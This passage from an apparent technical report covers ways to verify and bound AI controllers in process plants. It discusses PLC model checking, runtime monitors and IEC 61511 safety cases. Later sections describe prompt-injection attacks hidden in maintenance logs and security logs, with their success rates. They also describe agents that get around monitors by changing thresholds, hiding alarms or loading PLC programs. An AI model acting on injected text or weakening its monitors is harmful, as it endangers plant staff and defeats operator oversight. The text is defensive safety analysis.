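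The first applies to much of the Imperial group's own test. Twelve of the 20 acetone scenarios include a failed pump with a working standby, which a simple rule can start automatically. A fairer test would give the plant such rules first and count only the additional stops the agent prevented. It would also include experienced operators, because comparing the agent with an unattended plant provides little evidence about whether it should replace them. The acetone benchmark is public and allows for human participants, but Vyas and Mercangöz have not yet published a comparison with human operators.

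## Can control software be proved correct when AI writes it or is part of it?

A validator tests one proposed action at a time, and in Alhazmi's simulations a series of accepted actions still shut the plant down. Formal verification aims to prove, before the software runs, that it will meet a stated requirement for every possible sequence of inputs. Engineers have verified some fixed PLC programs this way for years. Verification is harder for programs that AI writes, and harder still when the controller is a trained neural network.

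### A pump and a closed valve

Suppose the tank's pump has a shut-off valve on its outlet. If the pump runs while the valve is closed, the trapped liquid heats up and can damage it. The program below is in Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal:

```
1  IF Start AND ValveOpen THEN
2      Pump := TRUE;
3  END_IF;
4  IF Stop OR NOT ValveOpen THEN
5      Pump := FALSE;
6  END_IF;
```

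A PLC works in scans. In each scan it reads all its inputs, runs the lines in order and then sets its outputs. The variable Pump keeps its value from one scan to the next unless a line changes it. Engineers can write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G (Pump → ValveOpen)

G means "at the end of every scan" and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". The pump must never be on with the valve closed.

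A model checker is a program that searches for a way to break such a requirement. Suppose the programmer had left "OR NOT ValveOpen" out of line 4. The program remembers only whether the pump is on, and its three inputs have eight combinations. Starting with the pump off, the checker tries all eight. One of them turns the pump on, but the valve is open in that case, so nothing is wrong yet. The checker then tries all eight with the pump already on, and two of them leave it running with the valve closed. It returns one of these as a counterexample:

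| Scan | Start | Stop | ValveOpen | Pump at end of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

An engineer who only tested whether the pump would start against a closed valve would have missed this error, because it occurs only when the valve closes after the pump has started. With the missing words restored, all 16 cases meet the requirement. The program has no other states, so the requirement holds however long it runs.

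Real programs have too many states to list. Bounded model checking instead turns the first k scans into one large logical formula, and a solver looks for inputs that break the requirement. It can miss errors that appear after those k scans. If a scan takes 100 milliseconds, the check must cover about 100 scans to find an error that appears only after a 10-second timer runs out. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) removes the bound with k-induction. The tool first checks the opening k scans, then proves that whenever the requirement has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next. For the pump, k = 1 is enough, because line 4 switches the pump off in any scan with the valve closed, whatever happened before.

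### What CERN found

CERN, the particle physics laboratory, develops PLCverif, a tool that translates PLC programs into a form that model checkers accept. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used it on the system that keeps people away from the beam of one of CERN's accelerators (*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, 2022). The accelerator has 16 access zones, whose PLCs all run the same program with different settings.

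One function in that program, about 700 lines long, had roughly 5 × 10^555 combinations of inputs and settings. PLCverif proved the function's safety requirement for all 16 groups of doors and other safety devices in 41 seconds. The solver manipulates formulas instead of trying each combination, much as you can use algebra to show that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without testing every number.

A second function, which controls the switch between running the beam and letting people in, failed two of its checks. In one case, the written specification left out a variable. In the other, the program's logic for when to release an access key was wrong, and engineers fixed it before the system went into service. Some other functions had too many combinations to check.

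In *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) verified a complete program that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, an accelerator centre in Darmstadt, Germany. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it. Across CERN's verification projects, the most common problem was an incomplete requirement rather than a bug. For example, one rule turns an output on when signal A is true, another turns it off when signal B is true, and neither covers the case where both are true. In PLC code the later line takes effect, so the output then depends on the order in which someone typed the lines.

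Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not count the problems of each type. Their results should apply best to factory interlocks, which also consist mainly of yes-or-no signals and fixed conditions. They are weaker evidence that programs that calculate flows or run PID loops can be verified.

### Timers, numbers and size

According to *PLCverif* (2022), few PLC engineers use model checking, mainly because the mathematical model is difficult to write and many real programs have too many states. Numeric variables make the second problem worse. One 16-bit timer can hold 65,536 values, and two have more than four billion combinations. Dantas and colleagues' tool treats each numeric variable as a symbol instead of listing its values. On small test programs with timers, it was 400 to 2,000 times faster than an older method, which sometimes failed to finish within two minutes.

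Some established verification tools still fail on programs with timers. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by the manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA, tested PLCverif with one of its standard model checkers on 32 such programs. The tool reached no definite result on any of the 174 requirements, compared with 87% of requirements for programs with decimal numbers. Timers are common in plants, for instance to give a pump time to build up pressure before a low-flow interlock can stop it.

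Manufacturers also hide the code of some standard functions. The CERN team had to write its own version, about 100 lines long, of a function that raises an error if a device does not confirm a command in time. The team checked this version against simulations of the original. The proof for GSI depends on the two behaving the same way, including in situations that nobody simulated.

A tool can even prove a requirement for a model that doesn't match the program. A predecessor of Dantas and colleagues' tool ignored the timer in a traffic-light program, so the orange light never came on in its model. Every safety requirement for the lights then passed because nothing could happen in the model.

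### When AI writes the program

Language models can write Structured Text from a description in ordinary words. LLM4PLC, published in 2024, and the later Agents4PLC combined them with the tools described above. The general procedure is:

1. A language model writes the program, and often the formal requirements too.
2. A compiler checks that the program follows the rules of the language, and any errors go back to the model.
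3. A model checker searches for a violation, and any counterexample goes back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the program passes or reaches a limit on attempts.

For the faulty pump program, the language model would receive the two-scan trace and could add the missing words to line 4.

Tu and colleagues compared these systems with their own, SemaPLC, which also runs each program and tests its outputs. Averaged over seven language models, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of 117 small tasks, Agents4PLC 63.9% and LLM4PLC 30.2%. A program passed if it met at least 80% of a task's requirements. Requirements with no definite result counted as failures, which made some programs look worse than they were. On 65 larger tasks, where the code had to fit into an existing project, SemaPLC's programs produced the same outputs as a correct program only about half the time.

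One of the larger tasks came from a coking refinery. The program had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed, with sensor failure taking priority. The code from Agents4PLC compiled, but a later line replaced 2,500 with 500 when both conditions were true. SemaPLC's first version used 2,500 for both low flow and sensor failure, but SemaPLC corrected this after a test run showed the wrong value.

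A program that compiles may therefore still be wrong, and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*. They gave eight language models 301 tasks and compared every output with a correct program's after every scan. With four existing ways of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Chen and colleagues' own method generates five candidates and picks one by running tests that the model wrote beforehand. With this method, 83% of the programs behaved correctly on average, and 88% did with the best model. Many errors were brief, and a check of only the final outputs would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs. These results provide little evidence about proof, however, because the versions of LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC in this comparison left out the model checker.

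In the hardest test, the code controls a simulated machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 of these tasks, such as gripping a part and lifting it. One typical faulty program signalled the gripper to close, waited a fixed time and then raised the lift. When the gripper was slow, but still within its permitted range, the lift rose without the part.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of runs on the easy tasks but 25% on the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. In the hard tasks that involved moving machinery into position, 65% of its runs broke a safety rule. Adding LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC or two similar systems did not consistently improve the results. GPT-5.5 was no longer among the strongest models by the end of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

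The results for Agents4PLC suggest that proof can help when it succeeds. Its model checker confirmed the requirements in 11 of the 100 tasks, and the programs for those tasks succeeded in 37 of 40 runs without breaking a safety rule, though the tasks may have been easier. The main difficulty was that most programs never got a proof, and in 69 tasks the checker ran out of time.

### A controller that AI designs

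AI can also design a conventional controller and then leave it to run alone. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a line that winds flexible film from one roller to another. If the tension is wrong, the film wrinkles or tears. Language-model agents estimated the line's properties from its data, tuned three types of controller on a simulator and chose one that multiplies the readings by fixed numbers. After a trial on the line, the agents proposed new numbers. Each change had to pass another simulation, which checked that the motors stayed within their limits, that performance improved and that the controller could tolerate errors in the model of the line.

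After two rounds of changes, the typical tension error fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for model predictive control. The "real" line in the experiments was a second simulation with different values for friction, roller size and other properties, although the abstract describes a laboratory-scale line. Li and colleagues leave tests on hardware to future work.

The simulation check tests the controller only under chosen conditions and does not prove it correct. But the finished controller is a short formula, so an engineer can analyse it with established mathematics, for example to show that disturbances die away as long as the line behaves like its model. Vyas and Mercangöz's heater controller can't be analysed this way, because the language model generates each move afresh and a simulator can only check the moves one by one.

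### Bounding a neural network

A reinforcement-learning controller is usually a neural network, which is also a formula, but a much longer one. Verifying it means working out the range of outputs it can produce for a given range of inputs.

Suppose a tiny network sets the tank's inlet valve from the level x, in per cent. It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero or a positive number:

h₁ = max(0, x − 30)

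h₂ = max(0, x − 40)

opening = 80 − 3h₁ + 2h₂

The requirement is that the valve never opens more than 60% while the level is between 40% and 60%. Interval arithmetic calculates lower and upper bounds for each value in the network from the bounds on its inputs. Over this range, h₁ lies between 10 and 30 and h₂ between 0 and 20. The upper bound on the valve opening is therefore 80 − 3 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 90, and the lower bound is 80 − 3 × 30 + 2 × 0 = −10. Because the upper bound is above 60%, the method cannot prove the requirement.

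The requirement is nevertheless true, because for levels in this range the formula simplifies to 90 − x, so the actual opening is between 30% and 50%. The bound of 90 is too high because it combines the value of h₁ at a level of 40% with the value of h₂ at 60%, and the tank cannot be at both levels at once.

Splitting the range into four steps of five points allows a proof that one calculation over the whole range could not give. For levels between 40% and 45%, h₁ is between 10 and 15 and h₂ is between 0 and 5, so the maximum is 80 − 30 + 10 = 60. The maximums for the next three steps are 55, 50 and 45.

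Larger networks make both problems worse. Each layer of neurons adds slack to the bounds. Splitting one input into four parts takes four calculations, but doing the same with ten inputs takes more than a million. Modern tools reduce the work by tracking how neurons depend on one another. An annual competition compares the tools' speed and the size of the problems they can solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the following year.

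Proving that the tank will never overflow takes more than a tight bound on the valve, because overflow also depends on the pump, the flow and how the level responds. The proof has to alternate between the network and a model of the tank, and the bounds become looser again step after step.

A language model is far larger, and its inputs have no clear range like the tank's level. Nobody can define the set of all alarm messages, equipment descriptions and operator notes that might appear in a prompt. The output is just as hard to specify. The requirement that the setpoint stay between 40% and 60% is precise, but two lines of ordinary code after the model can enforce it without any proof about the model. A plant would rather prove that the agent chooses a sensible remedy for the fault, but there is no formula for that.

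### Three separate claims

"The software is proved correct" can mean that the code meets its specification, that the specification is right, or that the plant behaves as the model assumes. A model checker establishes only the first. The pump program shows how the specification can be wrong and how the plant can behave differently from the model.

If the only requirement is that the pump never runs against a closed valve, a program with the single line "Pump := FALSE" meets it, because the pump never runs. Engineers need a second requirement, for example that the pump runs whenever someone presses Start, the valve is open and nobody has pressed Stop.

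The plant can also differ from the model. ValveOpen is a sensor signal, which can be wrong. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it had stuck shut. With the same error, the pump program would run the pump against a closed valve, and every step of the proof would still be valid.

Specifications are sometimes wrong even in research on verification. Dantas and colleagues tested a program that should stop motor A and then start motor B. They required that the two motors never run together and that B never runs while A is stopped. Together these rules forbid motor B from ever running. The tool found that the program violated the second rule. The paper calls this violation a real safety defect, but the rule itself seems to be at fault. Tu and colleagues had engineers review the 117 tasks they took from Agents4PLC, and the first review found defective requirements in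 43. Some of these requirements were contradictory, and others were true of any program.

AI can make the same mistake in both the code and the specification. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor confirmed when the part had arrived. The language model misinterpreted the sensor's signal as meaning that the receiver was ready. It wrote a program that waited for the signal before opening the gripper, and it wrote requirements that specified the same order. The program passed the model checker, but in all three test runs the gripper held the part until time ran out. These appear to be the three failures among the 40 runs of verified programs. The checker had no model of the machine and allowed the sensor to switch on at any time, so it could not detect that the signal would never come before the gripper opened.

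### Would cheap proofs move the bottleneck?

When a model checker runs out of time, a person or an AI can sometimes write a proof instead, with each step in a form that a small program can check. That program rejects any invalid step, so the author does not have to be reliable. If AI could write such proofs for PLC code with little effort, they might cover many of the timers and large programs that model checkers cannot handle. Engineers could also get a new proof after every edit, which they would need because a proof applies to only one version of the code. SemaPLC already discards all earlier test results whenever the code changes.

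Easier proofs would help verify code that AI writes, since Agents4PLC's checker ran out of time on 69 tasks. At CERN, which had experts and mature tools, incomplete requirements were already the most common problem, and easier proofs would probably put many more plants in the same position. No study has yet measured this in a factory, so the conclusion rests on evidence from accelerators and benchmarks.

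AI could help with specifications too, by listing the cases that a requirement leaves open or by turning it into example traces that an operator can read. The gripper task is a reason not to let one model write both the program and the requirements without review. GSI guards against a shared misunderstanding by having separate teams for the requirements, the code and the verification. Another safeguard is to put errors into a program on purpose and see whether checking it against the requirements reveals them. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 faulty programs to test their own benchmark this way.

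A simulated machine would have exposed the gripper's mistake within seconds, but a simulation is also a model, and Kim and colleagues have not compared theirs with physical equipment. For the pump, somebody still has to close the real valve and check whether the signal changes and how long the pump takes to stop.

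## Can fixed limits make an unproved agent safe?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model or a large neural network will always choose a safe action. Runtime assurance avoids the need for that proof. Engineers instead verify a monitor that watches the plant and a fallback that can keep it safe, both of which are much simpler than the agent. The monitor switches to the fallback before harm becomes unavoidable.

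*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 in May 2016, sending the aircraft into a dive. The monitor predicted a collision with the ground, and the fallback rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. It would have done the same for a conscious pilot who had misread the altitude. A plant can use the same design with an AI agent in the pilot's place, and engineers who later replace the agent do not have to verify the monitor again.

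### When must the monitor take over?

Suppose the tank is allowed to fill to 5.0 metres. With the inlet fully open, the level can rise by 0.01 metres per second, and the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close. At 4.9 metres the tank has not overflowed, but it is too late to prevent an overflow by closing the valve. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states a plant is allowed to be in from the smaller set of safe states, from which the fallback can keep it within its limits indefinitely. They compare a plant that is within its limits but not in a safe state to a car that has not yet crashed but is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour.

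The monitor gets a reading every 5 seconds, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.05 metres. The latest safe point to take over is:

threshold = limit − rise rate × (closing time + reading interval) − sensor error

threshold = 5.0 − 0.01 × (20 + 5) − 0.05 = 4.70 metres

In the worst case, the sensor shows 4.69 metres when the real level is 4.74, so the monitor does nothing. Five seconds later the level is 4.79 and the valve starts to close. If liquid keeps entering at the full rate until the valve has shut, the level reaches 4.99.

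A wider margin reduces production. Suppose an engineer doubles the margin, so that the monitor takes over at 4.40 metres instead of 4.70. The pump then stops for 200 seconds when the level is 2.5 metres and the inlet is fully open, and the level reaches 4.50 metres before the pump restarts. The monitor would not have intervened at the old threshold, but at the new one it shuts the inlet, and the stage that feeds the tank has to stop for no reason. Unnecessary interventions also make people distrust the system. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the F-16 system off.

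The wider margin can still be worthwhile. The tank's separate safety system closes its own valve at 95%, or 4.75 metres here, and the level could still rise that far after a takeover at 4.70 metres. A faster valve is a better solution. If it closed in 5 seconds, the monitor could take over as late as 4.85 metres.

### Simplex, shields and barrier functions

The Simplex architecture is the oldest of the three main designs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process-control systems, then about 20 years old. A decision module predicts where each of the agent's commands would take the plant, and applies this rule:

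if F(x, u) is in S, use u; otherwise use the fallback's command

Here x is the plant's current state, u is the agent's command, F is a model that predicts the next state, and S is the set of safe states. Engineers can calculate S in advance for a simple plant. If the plant is complicated, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it reaches a condition the engineers know to be safe, but predictions become less accurate further into the future.

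Engineers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If it did so as soon as the level fell to 4.69 metres, control could switch back and forth and wear out the valve. The monitor could instead wait until the level falls to 4.3 metres, or until an operator resets it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

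Shielding suits an agent that chooses from a list of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open inlet adds 1 to 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Software treats the problem as a game against the worst flows possible within these ranges. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, even with those flows. It blocks the agent from opening the inlet when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice.

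A control barrier function restricts the agent gradually. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the filter enforces

dh/dt + α × h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α sets how early the filter intervenes. For the tank, h could be 5.0 minus the level. With α at 0.02 per second, the level may rise no faster than 0.02 × h. At 4.0 metres that allows 0.02 metres per second, which is more than the inlet can supply, so the agent is free to do as it likes. At 4.75 metres it allows 0.005, half the full rate, and at 5.0 it allows none. If the agent asks for more, the filter chooses the closest permitted command. This version assumes a valve that responds almost at once. With a 20-second valve, the calculation would have to include the valve's position.

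Recent work on these designs is mostly theory and small tests. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter on a simulation of four connected tanks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend Simplex for vehicles and drones that use large AI models, but would not let those models control the machine directly. The rule-based limits on ENEOS's AI do a similar job in a working plant, but the companies have not published a proof for them.

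Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the monitor adds cost, more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. Where a plant needs it, any of the three designs can stop an unproved agent from overflowing the tank, provided the readings are correct, the fallback works and the description of the plant is accurate. If the hot-water tank's inlet could actually add 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank even if the shield worked as designed.

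### When the reading is wrong

If the level sensor reads 0.5 metres too low, the monitor does not act until the real level reaches 5.2 metres. If the reading stuck at 67%, as it did at Toledo, the monitor would never act. An attacker who can forge the reading can keep it at 3.0 metres while the tank overflows.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studied forged readings in mobile phone networks. Earlier guarantees assumed that the monitor's errors were zero or random, and an attacker's errors are neither. Ignoring random noise, Al-Eryani proved that a monitor can withstand q forged signals only if the signals left after removing any 2q would still determine whether the system is safe. To withstand one forged level reading (q = 1), the tank's monitor therefore needs three level sensors. If it had only two and they showed 3.0 and 4.8 metres, no software could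 tell from those readings alone which was false.

In Al-Eryani's example network, three sensors that an attacker could not reach raised the number of forged signals the monitor could withstand from two to six. A plant can wire these sensors directly to the monitor, away from the network the agent uses. They should also work differently from the ordinary sensors, because identical copies can share a design fault (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). At Toledo, a second instrument calibrated for the same heavier liquid would also have been wrong, but a radar gauge would have avoided that error because it measures the distance to the surface.

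When the readings conflict, the monitor can act on the worst level that fits them. If they are 3.0 and 4.8 metres, it closes the inlet. This prevents an overflow, but anyone who can forge a high reading can stop production. Digital signatures do not solve the problem, because they confirm which device sent a reading but not that it is accurate.

### When the fallback cannot help

Closing the inlet usually makes a tank safe. A reactor may have no equivalent action, because a reaction that produces its own heat can continue after the feed stops. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, a fault prevented the safety system from opening a vent valve beyond 20%. A monitor may detect such a danger in time and still have no command that would help.

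The fallback should have its own valve, because a stuck inlet valve would otherwise disable both the agent and the fallback. Staff should test the fallback regularly. Slowing the process also helps, because the monitor can then intervene later. If a narrower inlet pipe halved the maximum rate of rise to 0.005 metres per second, the monitor could intervene at about 4.82 metres. A rate limit in software would not justify the same threshold, because the valve could still fail fully open.

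A person is a poor fallback for a fast process. If an operator needs five minutes to notice the monitor's warning, understand it and order the valve to close, the delay grows from 25 to 325 seconds and the threshold falls to 1.70 metres. The agent would have to keep the tank about two thirds empty for the operator to be a reliable safeguard.

### When every move is allowed

Alhazmi's agents shut down a simulated plant through a series of actions that the validator had accepted one by one. Limits on individual commands are especially weak against this. If an agent may raise a setpoint by 2 points at a time, ten permitted changes raise it by 20. It could also add a little heat, reduce the cooling slightly and increase the feed, while keeping each value within its range. Engineers can limit the total change per hour and require a person to approve anything beyond that limit. They can also have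 the monitor check the plant's condition, such as the reactor's temperature, as well as the commands.

The monitor still protects only against harms that somebody has specified. The shield on the hot-water tank reduces valve wear because Alshiekh and colleagues included the three-second rule. Without that rule, the agent could have opened and closed the valve every second and never broken a limit. Listing every such harm in advance is hard, as the managers of the Trane buildings found.

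Adding limits can also create conflicts between them. For example, closing the tank's inlet may overfill the vessel that feeds it. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions for aircraft. A single system can account for all the dangers together, which produces better decisions but costs much more to develop. Alternatively, separate monitors can follow an order of priority, so the aircraft may cross a less important boundary to avoid hitting the ground.

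### Instructions hidden in logs and manuals

A language-model agent reads text as well as measurements, and some of that text comes from suppliers, contractors and other outsiders. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document or log, and the model follows it as if it came from the operator.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested attacks on five language models using invented industrial documents, and 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. One of the tasks was to write maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Success rates ranged from 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The most effective instructions told the model to replace a true fact with a false one. They worked in 97% of attempts on the maintenance task, and in 45% of attempts against Claude across all tasks.

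Watson and colleagues suggest that these instructions succeed because they look like ordinary corrections. That is a particular problem in a plant, where a genuine note may well say that a level sensor reads half a metre too high. They recommend checking facts against more than one source. Their test used several old models, none of which controlled equipment, so the percentages do not predict how a modern agent would behave in a plant.

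Defences make it harder to mislead a model through the data it reads, but they do not stop every attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini review computer security logs. An attacker can insert an instruction into such logs by typing it as a username. A plain order to ignore previous instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. A false claim to come from an administrator did so 68% of the time, but only 15% when the prompt warned that log entries were untrusted. When the model had to summarise the logs, a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of harmless worked 96% of the time without defences, and 38% when the model could only choose between fixed summaries.

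Runtime assurance is strongest against false text. The tank's monitor reads a level sensor and no text, so a false maintenance note cannot change its threshold. The note could still make the agent choose a poor setpoint within the limits and spoil a batch. A monitor that is a second language model reading only the agent's messages does not give the same protection. Al-Eryani concludes that such a monitor has no defence against an attacker who controls those messages.

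### Commands that bypass the monitor

A monitor can block only the commands that pass through it. An agent with a password for the engineering workstation could load a new PLC program, hide an alarm or change the threshold from 4.70 to 5.70 metres. It might do so for an innocent reason, such as a request to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

An agent can also misjudge where its actions take effect. Suppose engineers test an agent on a digital twin and tell it in the prompt that the plant is simulated. If someone has mistakenly connected the twin to the live DCS, the agent's commands will move real valves. The agent may rely on the prompt and carry on even if some readings do not fit a simulation.

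During a test, having no network connection to the plant is therefore a much stronger safeguard than a sentence in the prompt. In normal operation, the agent's account should be able to write only to the setpoints it needs, within a fixed range and at a limited rate. Changes to PLC programs and monitor thresholds should require a separate account, or a physical key on the controller.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants push data out to AI systems, through one-way transfers where possible, so that the AI has no permanent path into the control network. That works for an agent that only gives advice. An agent that controls equipment needs a connection back in, but that connection can be limited to accepting a number for a named setpoint. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines, which would help investigators determine who or what changed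 a value.

### When the model or the plant changes

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of model drift, in which an AI becomes less accurate because the process no longer resembles its training data. A new raw material or a replaced pump could cause this. The monitor would still prevent an overflow, but it might have to take over more often, so a rising number of takeovers is a useful early sign of drift. The agencies advise plants to decide in advance how far the AI's performance may fall before they go back to controlling the process without it.

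Vyas and colleagues note that a cloud provider may also change the model itself without notice. They recommend using a fixed version of the model, recording the version with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The new version passes if the validator accepts its actions, even if it words its answers differently.

The monitor's own numbers go out of date too. If wear slows the inlet valve from 20 to 30 seconds, the threshold should fall to 4.60 metres. A monitor still set to 4.70 could let the level reach 5.10, even though its software has not changed and the original calculation was correct. Maintenance staff need to time the valve regularly, and engineers need to recalculate the threshold whenever it slows down.

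## What must a safety case show before an agent may act?

The tank's threshold of 4.70 metres is safe only if the valve closes in 20 seconds, the sensor is accurate and nobody changes the threshold by mistake. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It sets out conditions like these, with evidence that they hold. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

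### A short case for a column

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. "The shut-off valve will close in an emergency" is a claim, and "it closed in all 12 tests" is evidence. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. If the tests took place with the plant cold and empty, the argument must include reasons why the valve would also close when the plant is hot and under pressure.

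Suppose steam heats a distillation column and a condenser cools the vapour at the top. If the steam brings in more heat than the condenser removes, the pressure rises and could eventually burst the column. An agent may set the steam flow between 8 and 12 tonnes per hour, changing it by at most 0.2 tonnes every 15 minutes. A high-pressure alarm tells the operator to cut the steam. If the pressure keeps rising, a safety instrumented system closes a separate steam valve. (A real column would also have a relief valve, which this example leaves out.)

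The main claim is that the agent may change the steam setpoint without approval during normal running, because the column will burst no more than once in 10,000 years. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will rarely cause a pressure upset | With a working condenser, every permitted steam flow is manageable | Heat calculations, a plant trial at 12 tonnes on a hot day, records of the agent's decisions |
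| The operator and the safety system will act in time | The pressure rises slowly enough for both | Timed exercises, valve tests |
| The agent cannot weaken either of them | Its account can write only to the steam setpoint | Attempts to change alarms and trip limits from that account, a proof or test of the range check |
| The column can run without the agent | The old controls remain in place and operators still practise with them | Regular shifts with the agent switched off |

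The main claim covers only "normal running". The case does not support using the agent during start-up, when levels and flows are unusual, or on the neighbouring column.

### How rarely may a safety function fail?

The operator and the safety system will sometimes fail, so the case needs a figure for how often. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61511 applies the same grades to process plants, and IEC (2003) set out the limits in its first edition:

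| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The table's middle columns apply to a function that waits for an emergency, such as closing the column's steam valve. The table's last column applies to a function that must work all the time because its failure leads directly to danger. A level describes the whole function, from sensor to valve, so a SIL 3 logic unit wired to a valve that often sticks does not make a SIL 3 function.

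These figures work best for parts that wear out at random. IEC notes that engineers can make only qualitative assessments of many systematic causes of failure, such as design errors. An AI model's mistakes are mostly systematic: they come from its training, its prompt or a situation that neither covered.

### What credit can ordinary control claim?

IEC 61511 calls the DCS and its loops the basic process control system. An agent that sends setpoints through the DCS would most naturally count as part of that system. The current edition dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2017, and IEC (2026) still sells it as the standing version. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, goes through its clauses in a podcast presented by its president, Ed Marszal, a long-standing member of the American committee on the subject. Four of them bear on the agent:

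- **Clause 8.2.2:** Engineers may not assume that ordinary control causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is about once in 11 years.
- **Clause 9.3.2:** A safeguard that runs in ordinary control may claim to reduce risk by a factor of 10 at most.
- **Clause 9.3.4:** If ordinary control caused the upset, the analysis may count only one safeguard that runs in it. If something else caused the upset, it may count two.
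- **Clause 9.3.5:** Those safeguards must be separate enough from the cause, and from each other, to justify the reduction claimed.

A plant that wants to claim a risk reduction factor above 10 for its control system must design and manage that system to the full IEC 61511 standard, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017).

Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The DCS might control the flow, sound an alarm when the tubes get hot, and turn the flame down when the flow is low. If the flow loop fails, the plant can't count both the alarm and the automatic turn-down as safeguards, because the initial failure and both safeguards would then involve the same system. If a pump with a manual switch fails instead, the plant can count both. Marszal's calculations support the limit of two.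 Safeguards that share only the DCS processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents them from reaching a factor of 1,000.

For the column, an error by the agent is a failure of ordinary control, so the plant may count only one more safeguard in the DCS. It has to choose between the high-pressure alarm and, for example, a monitor that cuts the steam when it predicts too much pressure. The plant could count both if the monitor were built to the standard on separate hardware, with its own sensor and valve.

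A backup DCS controller does not count as separate either. Marszal explains that the backup takes over only if the system detects a fault in the first controller, so an undetected fault disables both. The tests on the acetone plant suggested that a second copy of the same language model has a similar weakness.

Marszal says in another episode from Kenexis that people object to the figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour at every risk meeting, because it would mean about ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops. He agrees that it is pessimistic for hardware but defends it because people can change ordinary control systems with few formal checks, for instance by leaving a loop in manual. Anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to build it as one. The clause keeps engineers from assuming too little risk, but it is not evidence that a new agent achieves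 even that rate.

### From 10,000 years to 1,000

Layer-of-protection analysis multiplies how often an upset starts by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose the pressure upset starts once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred:

accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This equals one accident in 10,000 years, which meets the column's target. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of the upset and of each other.

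Now suppose the agent also manages the alarms and may hide those it classes as unimportant. On a hot afternoon it raises the steam and predicts a small, harmless rise in pressure. When the high-pressure alarm comes on, the agent hides it as a normal result of the change. The misjudgement that caused the upset has also kept the news from the operator. If this happens every time, the operator fails with probability 1:

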